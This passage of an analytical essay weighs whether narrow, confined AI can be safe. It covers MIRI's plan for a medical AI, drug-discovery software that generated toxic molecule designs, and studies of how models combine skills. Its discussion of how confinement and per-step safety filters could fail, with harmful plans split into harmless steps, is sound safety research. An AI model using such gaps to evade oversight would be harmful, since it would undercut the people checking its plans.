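Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a program has seen ten yes-or-no cases and has to guess the eleventh. Of all the possible rules that fit the first ten, exactly half give "yes" for the eleventh. So no way of guessing beats chance unless it assumes that some rules are more likely than others, and a specialized system can use assumptions that suit its field. They add that a model learning many tasks at once can get worse at some of them, because the tasks share the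 limited capacity of one network. They doubt that an AI that predicts protein structures and also folds laundry would predict those structures as well as AlphaFold does.

The theorem covers every conceivable world, including ones without any regularities, so it proves less than it seems to. In the real world, many fields share the same logic, mathematics and physics, and a system may gain more from learning those fields together than it loses. Experiments are needed to show how much skill carries over. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general model can perform well by sending each question to a specialised part of itself. A single product could then get the benefits of specialisation without being confined to one field.

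Their goal is hard to reconcile with confining systems to one field. They want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any human task, including strategy and persuasion, and to do useful tasks that people can't. An AI that specialised in proteins but could learn to specialise in persuasion within days would stay narrow only until someone gave it a new assignment. Their evidence supports building specialists, but a safe middle ground also requires specialists that can't easily change field.

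### MIRI's plan for a medical AI

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics so that it doesn't learn to model humans. More surprising support comes from MIRI, the institute most closely associated with the argument that no safe middle ground exists. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (15 September 2025) describes how an AI might cure cancer without killing everyone.

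The note describes a hypothetical single international project that has unlimited time and must stop at the first sign of danger, with all other advanced AI development banned. MIRI's immediate advice is to shut the project down, because it doesn't trust the people who would be in charge. But MIRI concedes that success isn't impossible. With the right people, such a project might be "merely extremely dangerous" instead of almost certainly fatal.

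The plan begins with a weak AI that reads medical papers and translates the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learns nothing directly about human psychology, the world outside medicine or how to reprogram itself, and make it more capable in cautious steps. MIRI thinks this new AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of old age before it showed any of the kinds of warning signs that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, already showed routinely.

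Translation is necessary because ordinary papers reveal too much about people. A drug trial report may mention that patients dropped out because they disliked the side effects, that a company paid for the study, and that the authors hope to persuade a regulator. Even a model trained only on biology papers would learn how people think and what they want.

#### Which subjects are most dangerous

MIRI treats everything an AI has to know as a safety burden, and some burdens are heavier than others. It guesses that these subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

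- programming, computer science and AI research
- human psychology and the prediction of individual people
- game theory, which deals with conflicts between parties who anticipate one another
- decision theory, which an AI could use to reason about its own goals and their long-term implications

Today's language models learn all of these fields at once, and some developers deliberately train them to do AI research. In Ngo's terms, MIRI's plan is a way to lower U, the strategic competence of the first system that can cure cancer. MIRI's ranking of the fields is plausible, since a system can use programming to make itself more capable and psychology to manipulate people. But MIRI presents the ranking as a guess and offers no experiments or estimates of how much safer a medical AI would be.

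MIRI also doesn't expect the restriction to last. It calls medical facts "shadows cast by a larger world", and thinks an AI that keeps getting better at medicine must eventually start reasoning about that world. In the placebo effect, for example, patients who take an inactive pill often report less pain, which suggests that they have beliefs that affect how they feel. The weak AI could leave that fact out. But many drug trials compare a treatment with an inactive one, so a system that has to explain trial results will find the same pattern in the numbers.

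#### Why MIRI still wouldn't try

MIRI's main objection is that developers who see a warning sign usually try one change after another until it disappears, without finding out what caused it. If each change has a 10% chance of fixing the fault and a 20% chance of only hiding it, developers who stop as soon as the sign disappears will have a hidden fault two times out of three. MIRI's plan depends on developers giving up at the first sign instead, even if the AI is close to curing cancer.

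MIRI says it would trust at most about ten people to do this. It adds that governments shouldn't take its word for who they are, and that it would be strange for the world to put MIRI's favourite researchers in charge. It doesn't expect the idea to work in practice and would prefer that nobody try it.

Even with these reservations, the note is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the dilemma. Ruthenis's third premise rules out a system with only part of the general ability, but MIRI describes a medical AI with "reasonably general prediction and steering capabilities" that does not work out game theory or worry about who might switch it off. MIRI accepts that such a middle ground might exist, and that an AI in it might be able to cure cancer. But it says the middle ground would be unstable because further training would carry the AI out of it, and it doubts that any real organisation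 would stop training in time.

### Harm from inside the field

Confinement does much less to stop people from misusing a system. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a test of software that a small American company normally used to find medicines. Within hours, the software generated designs for thousands of highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of them.

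The software contained no information about war, politics or the wider world. Its users had stated their goal completely in terms of what it did represent, so it met Baker's first condition. That condition ensures that an AI pursues the goal people give it, but the goal can be harmful. Checking the output doesn't prevent the harm either if the person checking wants a poison.

Developers also cannot simply leave out the dangerous knowledge. A medical AI could probably manage without game theory, but it needs to know what makes a molecule toxic to avoid harming patients. The toxicity predictions that Javorsky counts among AI's successes rely on the same knowledge.

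A list of toxic molecules is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to use it. Keep The Future Human points out that a rich criminal could already try to hire a team of chemists, but would have trouble finding people willing to do something so obviously wrong. Software would do the work regardless of its purpose unless developers built in restrictions, but a narrow tool replaces only part of the team. The risk would be greater with a tool for designing infectious agents, since those can spread by themselves.

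How risky a subject looks therefore depends on the danger being considered. MIRI ranks subjects by how soon they might make an AI dangerous in its own right, and medicine is fairly safe by that measure. For misuse, biology and chemistry are among the riskiest subjects, and decision theory is among the safest. Much of pure mathematics is low-risk in both respects, although some of it is useful for breaking codes.

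A medical middle ground would therefore need to limit who can use the system as well as what it learns. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough when a responsible company controls access. But people who download a model can usually remove its safeguards, so Aguirre wants strict limits on publishing powerful tools, similar to those on publishing details of nuclear and explosive technology.

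## Can models combine known skills in ways they were never shown?

Leaving dangerous facts out of an AI's training is of limited use if the AI can do harm with the remaining harmless facts. Its ability to do so depends largely on compositional generalization, which is how well it combines known skills in new ways.

The answer matters to both sides but doesn't clearly favour either. Thane Ruthenis's case against a middle ground depends on general intelligence being all-or-nothing. If models gradually get better at combining skills, an AI can be somewhat inventive, and that view looks weaker. But such an AI isn't necessarily safe, because a catastrophic plan may require only a new combination of familiar steps.

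### Too many combinations to memorise

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and a task needs five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

One example of every set, at 100 words each, would fill 825 trillion words, far more text than developers are known to have trained models on. If the order of the skills matters too, there are 120 times as many combinations. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) generalizes this. With H possible skills at each of T steps, there are Hᵀ tasks, so no model can learn them all one by one. A model that can do most of them must be combining skills in ways it was never shown.

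The model also has to carry out the combination without a mistake. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of twenty steps succeeds 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A model that starts at 95% but catches and fixes half of its errors reaches 97.5% per step and completes the chain 60% of the time.

Earlier systems did badly at this kind of task. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands for a network to translate into actions. Networks trained on "jump" alone, and on "twice" with other verbs, usually failed on "jump twice". In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that language models' accuracy fell steeply as tasks such as multiplication took more steps. Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers still teach models the parts of a task and then test them on the whole.

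### Skills practised separately

The OMEGA problems include a test of this kind. Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion weights, on two mathematical skills at a time, but never on a problem that needed both. The model got much better at most of the separate skills. For example, its accuracy on questions about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%.

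The model usually gained at most a few points on problems that needed both skills, and it gained nothing on those that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Its largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, on two pairs of skills, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where combination breaks down. Its tasks involve data structures, which are ways for a program to store information, such as a list. Starting from [1, 2, 3] and counting positions from zero, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

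They trained one copy of a 4-billion-weight model on single operations and another copy on whole tasks, then tested both at three levels of difficulty:

- **One skill, repeated.** The task might be to insert many items in a row. Practice on single insertions helped only slightly.
- **Several skills in turn.** With insertions and deletions mixed together, practice on single operations gave little or no benefit.
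- **Branches that merge.** The model has to work out several intermediate results and then join them. Both copies were almost perfect at the single operations, but the copy that had practised only those soon fell to nearly zero on whole tasks as they got longer.

The copy that practised whole tasks did much better at every level, and it was usually about as good at single operations as the copy that specialised in them. But it also got much worse as the branching tasks grew, and it improved only modestly on tasks that needed a skill it had never practised. Real plans often have branches. To start a cancer trial, for instance, a hospital has to prepare a drug, a way to measure its effects and a group of patients before it can bring them together.

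He and colleagues explain part of the gap with a theorem:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single steps it practised. C is the largest value, across all situations that can come up, of the number of times a whole task is expected to reach a situation divided by that situation's share of the practice. C can't be smaller than the number of steps. With twenty steps and an error rate of 1%, the lowest the limit can be is 20%, which is close to the 18% chance of at least one error if errors were independent.

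But C can be much larger. Suppose switching from inserting to deleting makes up one in 1,000 practice steps but comes up once in every whole task. A model that always gets the switch wrong, and makes no other errors, has an error rate of 0.1% on the practice steps but fails every whole task. So a developer who tests a model on separate steps learns little about whether it can carry out a plan.

### Can reinforcement learning teach combination?

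Sun and colleagues rewarded their model only for the separate skills, so the training did not directly encourage it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, rewarded combination itself. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16", so that the model couldn't have learned from pre-training what each one did. One function removes vowels and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. Applied in that order, they turn "banana" into "bnn" and then "bn".

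The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model, each function separately by fine-tuning it on worked examples. They then trained it with RL and tested it on combinations of functions that it hadn't practised during RL.

When the RL stage included only single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it could apply one function after another just as reliably, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function ones. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function ones, a gap too large to be explained by accumulated single-function errors. On three-function problems, more than half of its answers ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together.

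After RL on two-function problems, the model solved 64% of new two-function problems, about 30% of three-function problems and 15% of four-function ones, although it had never practised more than two functions together. It stopped ignoring the combination, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes on a single function. After fine-tuning on the same two-function problems instead, it solved only 15% of two-function problems and never more than 2.6% of three-function ones.

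Training on combining strings even helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after RL on strings alone. A model trained to combine strings that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

#### A conflicting result

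*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a different conclusion with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its problems use a number system with eleven elements and scrambled symbols, and in some of them the answer to one part is needed for the next. All the models learned the separate skills by fine-tuning, and some also saw worked examples with two parts. The researchers then used RL on problems with three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part examples improved greatly, and the others didn't improve at all.

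The table compares what the models had practised.

| Study | Combined problems in fine-tuning | Combined problems in RL | Effect of RL on combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None | None | Usually little or none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two functions | Large, and extends to longer chains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large |

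A likely explanation is that RL needs an occasional success to build on. The methods in these studies learn nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a two-part problem on each attempt, at least one of sixteen attempts will succeed 81% of the time. But if its chance on a harder problem is one in 1,000 and it makes eight attempts, at least one will succeed less than 1% of the time.

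If this is right, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model might have learned to combine skills had its RL started with two-part problems. But the two experiments also differ in problem type and model size, so only a direct test would settle this. Llama also didn't start entirely from scratch, because before Yuan and colleagues' experiment it had been trained on a lot of computer code, which is full of functions inside other functions.

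Rewarding combination also helps with tasks other than invented functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes RL on pairs of problems in which the model needs the first answer to solve the second. This raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-weight model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-weight one. But these models could already solve many of the chains without this training, so the result doesn't show that RL can create the ability in a model that lacks it.

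Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning (RL) only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. If so, the original model should catch up with the RL-trained one when both get enough tries. Yuan and colleagues found instead that, on chains of five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one try per problem to 25 points with about 1,000 tries.

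### Finding a combination and following one

Yuan and colleagues' string problems list the functions in order, so the model only has to follow the instructions. A hospital looking for a cure has no such list, so its task is much closer to novel planning.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), the model has to find the steps itself. It sees pictures of coloured grids before and after a change, and has to write a program that makes the same change using a set of 119 operations. These operations can form 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, although not all of these combinations fit together.

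Models that had learned only single operations by fine-tuning still solved none of the two-operation problems after RL. Worked examples helped, but only if they required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally doesn't, because a single half-turn gives the same result. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18% of new two-operation problems within 64 tries when its examples had no such shortcuts, and less than 1% when they did. As the number of examples without shortcuts increased from zero to 250, the success rate rose smoothly from 0% to 34%.

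Training on two-operation examples hardly helped with three-operation problems. RL after fine-tuning added about two percentage points with 64 tries and nothing with 256 or more. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, went from combining two functions to combining four or five. The results may differ because an extra operation makes a search much larger, while an extra function adds only one more line to a list of instructions.

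Countdown also requires a search, but RL did better on it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one experiment, they removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the pattern A ÷ B + C, such as 6 ÷ 3 + 5 = 7, or a four-number pattern built on it. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before RL, it could already write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them. RL on other patterns taught it when to use them.

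Some patterns were much harder than others. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, a solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model writes from left to right, so it has to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part that makes this a sensible start. When the smallest model produced a four-number answer with this shape, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first and 88% when the two sides of the division were equally complicated. For the largest model, the figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

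Many plans start with a step that makes sense only because of what comes later, as when a hospital stores blood samples for a test it hasn't developed yet. A weakness of this kind would therefore limit planning. But the weakness was already much smaller in a model with 7 billion weights, so relying on it for safety would be unwise.

### New kinds of method

Transformative generalization, which requires a new kind of method, goes beyond combination. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the model practises on equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, which it can solve by trying likely fractions. It then gets

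x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

No fraction solves this equation. But if you replace x with t − 2/t, nearly everything cancels and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵, and one solution is t⁵ = 8. So x is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, or about 0.196.

RL made the model better at the methods it practised, but its accuracy on problems like this stayed near zero in most of the seven categories. Accuracy rose by ten points in one category, where the model still used the old method on cases easy enough for it to work. On a problem about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because the practice had strengthened a habit that the model needed to drop.

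Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit. Their problems can be worked forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each direction suits about half of them. A model fine-tuned on both directions quickly learned through RL which to use, and its accuracy on harder problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models fine-tuned on only one direction never discovered the other, and finished at 51% and 58%.

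Someone who agrees with Ruthenis could say that devising new methods is the general ability models lack, and that combining skills only fills in the blanks of known procedures. The experiments on small models fit that view, but they also fit the view that new methods are harder to find and need larger models or more attempts. The research-level discoveries of 2026 are better evidence for this second view.

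### How much variety a model needs

If a model needed to see a fixed share of the 8 trillion combinations, it would never see enough. Experiments with image models suggest models may need far fewer. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators from scratch on simple shapes, so they knew exactly which combinations each model had seen.

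For a fixed number of pictures, models did better when the pictures covered more combinations, with fewer pictures of each. When a model had seen each shape in two colours on average, it drew about 40% of the missing combinations correctly. With six or more colours per shape, it drew all of them correctly. This was true whether there were eight colours in total or sixteen.

Suppose skills in a language model worked the same way. A thousand skills make 499,500 pairs, but if each skill had to appear with only six others, 3,000 pairs would be enough. The training needed would then grow with the number of skills rather than the number of combinations. Nobody has shown this for language models, and even for images it didn't hold for every pair of skills. Models that had to combine shape with the number of objects did badly however many combinations they saw, often because they drew objects that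 touched.

The models were much worse at going beyond the values they had seen in training. One trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Training on eight times as many pictures made no clear difference. So a model can be excellent at combining familiar things in new ways but still poor at handling unfamiliar things.

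### Scaffolds that do the combining

Even if a model is bad at combining skills, a system built around it can do this well. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies scaffolds that break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. To count the spam in a huge pile of messages, for example, the model writes a short program instead of reading the whole pile. The program splits the pile, sends each part to another copy of the model, and adds up the results. Each copy only has to sort a few messages, which is a familiar task.

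Zhang and colleagues used RL on short tasks to train a 30-billion-weight model to work inside such a scaffold. The model could then handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, and it improved less when it had to read everything itself. The strategy also carried over to new subjects. For instance, the model got better at finding similar mathematics problems after practising on documents with similar writing styles. But RL on a mixture of short tasks raised a stronger model's average score on eight harder tests by only 2.4 points, so what a model learns in a scaffold doesn't always transfer.

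Another of their experiments shows how much the scaffold can matter. They took 87 tasks that a specially trained model solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in random sets of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If its errors had been independent, the model should have completed at least 90% of the chains. It completed 55%, because a long record of earlier work made the later tasks harder. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Telling it to do this without the training lowered the figure from 55% to 47%.

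### What small models can show

Nearly all the trained models in these studies have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and the image models are smaller still. Researchers use models this small because they can afford to train the same one several times, changing one thing each time. They can also invent functions or symbols that the model can't have seen. Outsiders can do very little of this with a leading commercial model.

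This makes failures hard to interpret. When a small model fails to combine two skills, one kind of training wasn't enough for that model, but a much larger model might combine them easily. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading systems from early 2025, whose accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems got harder. Today's systems are far more capable, so those scores are out of date too.

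Successes are more informative, because if an 8-billion-weight model can learn to combine functions in new ways, the ability doesn't require general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense. The ability also seems to come in degrees, since accuracy rises gradually with more examples and falls gradually with longer chains. Both findings weaken the all-or-nothing picture, at least for combining skills. But the skills in these experiments are neatly separated and a program can check every answer, whereas nobody can list the skills involved in running a cancer programme, let alone test them one by one.

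### Harmful plans made of ordinary steps

A harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps. This makes it hard for a developer to use this gradual ability as a safety limit, by building an AI that can combine a few skills but not enough for a catastrophe. For example, honest people find out when a family will be on holiday, hire vans and carry furniture out of houses. Together, these steps can make up a burglary or a house move, with the same number of steps and the same skills.

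A limit on combination would therefore block useful and harmful plans alike. It would improve safety only if harmful plans tended to need more steps or stranger combinations than useful ones, and the opposite may be true, since destroying is usually easier than building. At 95% reliability per step, a five-step plan works 77% of the time and a twenty-step plan 36%. If the short plan is an attack and the long one is a cure, the limit blocks the cure more often than the attack. An attacker who can tolerate failure may also keep trying, and ten independent attempts at the twenty-step plan would succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

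Checking each step separately doesn't solve this, just as Scientist AI's guardrail can miss a dangerous question that a user splits into harmless-looking parts. In a scaffold like the one from Zhang and colleagues, each copy of the model handles a small, familiar task, so a filter would have to check the whole plan and predict its outcome.

Researchers could test this harmlessly by choosing an arbitrary outcome to stand in for harm. With invented string functions, for example, they could forbid any result containing "qq". They would train a model to find sequences of functions that produce a requested result, leaving every sequence that produces a forbidden result out of the training data. Then they would ask the model for forbidden and permitted results that need the same number of steps, and repeat the test with longer sequences and more varied training.

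If the model found the harmful combinations as easily as the permitted ones, leaving the harmful ones out of training would have given no protection, and each gain in usefulness would have brought an equal gain in danger. Park and colleagues' experiment suggests this outcome, since their model recovered the patterns they had removed, although its pre-training data probably included similar expressions. If the model found the permitted combinations well but the harmful ones poorly, developers would have some reason to think they could limit combination selectively. They would then need to test how much extra training removes the limit.

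## Do current systems devise new methods or follow known ones?

Outsiders can't check what a leading commercial model was trained on, so they need another way to tell whether it is working out an answer or remembering one, such as keeping a problem's structure and changing all the names.

### Planning problems with the names changed

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on eight kinds of problem from a 2023 competition for planning software. Each problem lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. For example, a truck might have to take a package from Paris to London by driving between connected cities. The researchers generated 360 new problems, then made a second version of each with random strings replacing every name, including the names of the actions. A program checked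 whether each plan worked. A 2026 revision added newer models.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one of the competition's tracks, doesn't use the meanings of names, so renaming has no effect on it. Without familiar names, GPT-4.1 failed, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

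Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the renamed problems. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure alone. It regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of problem and never the other four. After renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others. If it had depended on remembering similar problems, the drop should have been smaller on the kinds it recognised.

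This makes it unlikely that the models remembered the answers, but they may still have followed remembered procedures. Thane Ruthenis, whose 2023 argument treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing, expected models to handle meaningless names by substituting them into procedures they had learned. Gemini seems to have done something like this in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. It often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. This well-known method can produce a plan hundreds of steps long without any novel planning. The leading models also did especially well on problems with repetitive actions.

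Following a procedure for that long is still impressive. One of GPT-5's plans had 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need to be 99.96% accurate on each step to have an even chance of finishing it without a mistake.

But conventional planners usually solve these problems within seconds on a single processor, and nobody thinks they are close to general intelligence. They can do this because they are given every possible action and its exact effects. In medical research, much of the work is finding out what effects an action has.

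### Research projects with the method withheld

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the hospital's problem. The researchers built 60 research projects in 11 fields, including medicine, and gave AI systems the same projects with different amounts of guidance. In one project, the system must predict how a two-dimensional pattern changes over time. With full guidance, it is given the equation that governs the pattern and a procedure for solving it. At the next level, it is given only the type of equation to look for and numerical methods that might suit it. At the last level, it is given only the data, the goal and a description of the required output.

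The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a scaffold and scored each out of 100. The table shows the average and some individual results.

| System | Full procedure | Method only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" reasoning | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "xhigh" reasoning | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
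| MiMo V2.5 Pro in MiMo Code | 27.73 | 11.33 | 11.50 |

Removing the procedure lowered scores by about 22 points on average, and removing the method as well lowered them by only 2.5 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete procedure, rather than choosing the method. The systems' use of computing power is consistent with this. Compared with when they had the full procedure, they processed 59% more text when told only the method, but only 25% more when told neither. Systems told only the method were apparently limited to one approach without being told how to carry it out.

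The 22-point drop probably has more than one cause. In the project about patterns, the full procedure includes the equation, which a system with less guidance has to find from the data. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect failures to discover a fact rather than failures to carry out a method.

The small drop in performance when the researchers withheld the method also doesn't show that the systems can devise new kinds of method. The researchers drew their projects from existing scientific work and prepared a reference solution for each, so a suitable method already existed. The systems only had to pick a method that worked. A system could therefore get full marks without reaching the top of the novelty scale, which runs from variation to new methods.

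Following a procedure and finding one are partly separate skills. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting scored almost equally when they had the full procedure, but 11 points apart without it. The researchers ran Opus 5 only once, so that gap is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained almost 11 points on the unguided projects when it reasoned for longer. To limit a model to following procedures, a developer would therefore have to control how much it could reason, as well as what it had learned.

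Zhou and colleagues tested models from mid-2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what AI can now do.

### The mathematics of 2026

People or programs could already solve many of the problems in the planning tests and ASI-Bench. But an open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model can't solve it by reproducing one.

The first major result came in May, when an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

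In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them worked the whole time. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a stronger result that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced in November. They had used AI heavily, and their proof needs no outside force.

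The unit-distance result was a counterexample, and finding one sometimes requires only a long search for a single object that breaks a rule. But AI has also helped to prove general statements.

Proofs can also come from a long search. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* recounts an interview with the mathematician from before the Riemann proof. Litt suggested that existing ideas may be enough to resolve a number of old conjectures if somebody is willing to try hundreds of variations. A person might give up after a handful, but a model can keep going. He thought that other problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, needed new ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing.

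Models may also be more likely than people to attempt something that published work says is impossible. Quanta Magazine describes an AI constructing a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Ignoring a mistaken paper doesn't by itself require a new method, although Kekulé also had to drop a false assumption to find the benzene ring.

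#### A proof that experts have taken apart

The clearest evidence about the ideas comes from a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose that no zero has a real part above some number θ. The standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is then wrong by at most roughly

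x^θ

ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis implies that θ can be ½, which is the best possible value. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only some fixed θ below 1.

On 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists who have worked through the proof had long expected one to need new concepts, but it instead relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

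This is a new combination rather than a new kind of method, but it was still very valuable. According to Maksym Radziwiłł, who also developed some of the techniques, most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker one. A system that can only combine known ideas can therefore be far more inventive than the phrase "variations on its training data" implies.

The unit-distance result looks similar. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers notes that OpenAI's model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, though he would not credit the solution itself to any human. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work. The parts of a proof tend to look familiar once people understand it, so experts may also say that many good human proofs use "well-known ideas".

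#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

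*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described where the ideas came from. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

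It is hard to do the same with whole numbers, because checking that a zero is repeated involves differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge set out to combine two very different ideas from a simple test case, one of them new, and worked out which harder setting resembled that case. This led the pair to theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts to handle a sum of length X, or about 1,000 lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

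By this account, the proof applies an old argument in a new setting and rebuilds its missing part from known tools and some new ideas. You could call that a new combination or a new method, since it does something nobody could do before and Boden saw no clear line between exploring a set of rules and changing them.

Alpöge supplied the general approach, and Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end, when they had to make the approach work in full. Zhou and colleagues found this step hardest for AI systems. The results likely differ because a model can see exactly where a proof fails in Lean, but can seldom locate an error that precisely from a scientist's data.

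The proof is therefore evidence about a person and a model working together. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

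Nobody outside the project can yet judge how new the ideas are. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This suggests that it combines known ideas on an enormous scale, though it could also contain new ones.

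#### How far experts' expectations help

In March, before any of these results, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Williams quotes this remark and Tao's later guess that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A new connection alone would meet Tao's condition, so we can't infer from the proof that AI has created a new type of mathematics.

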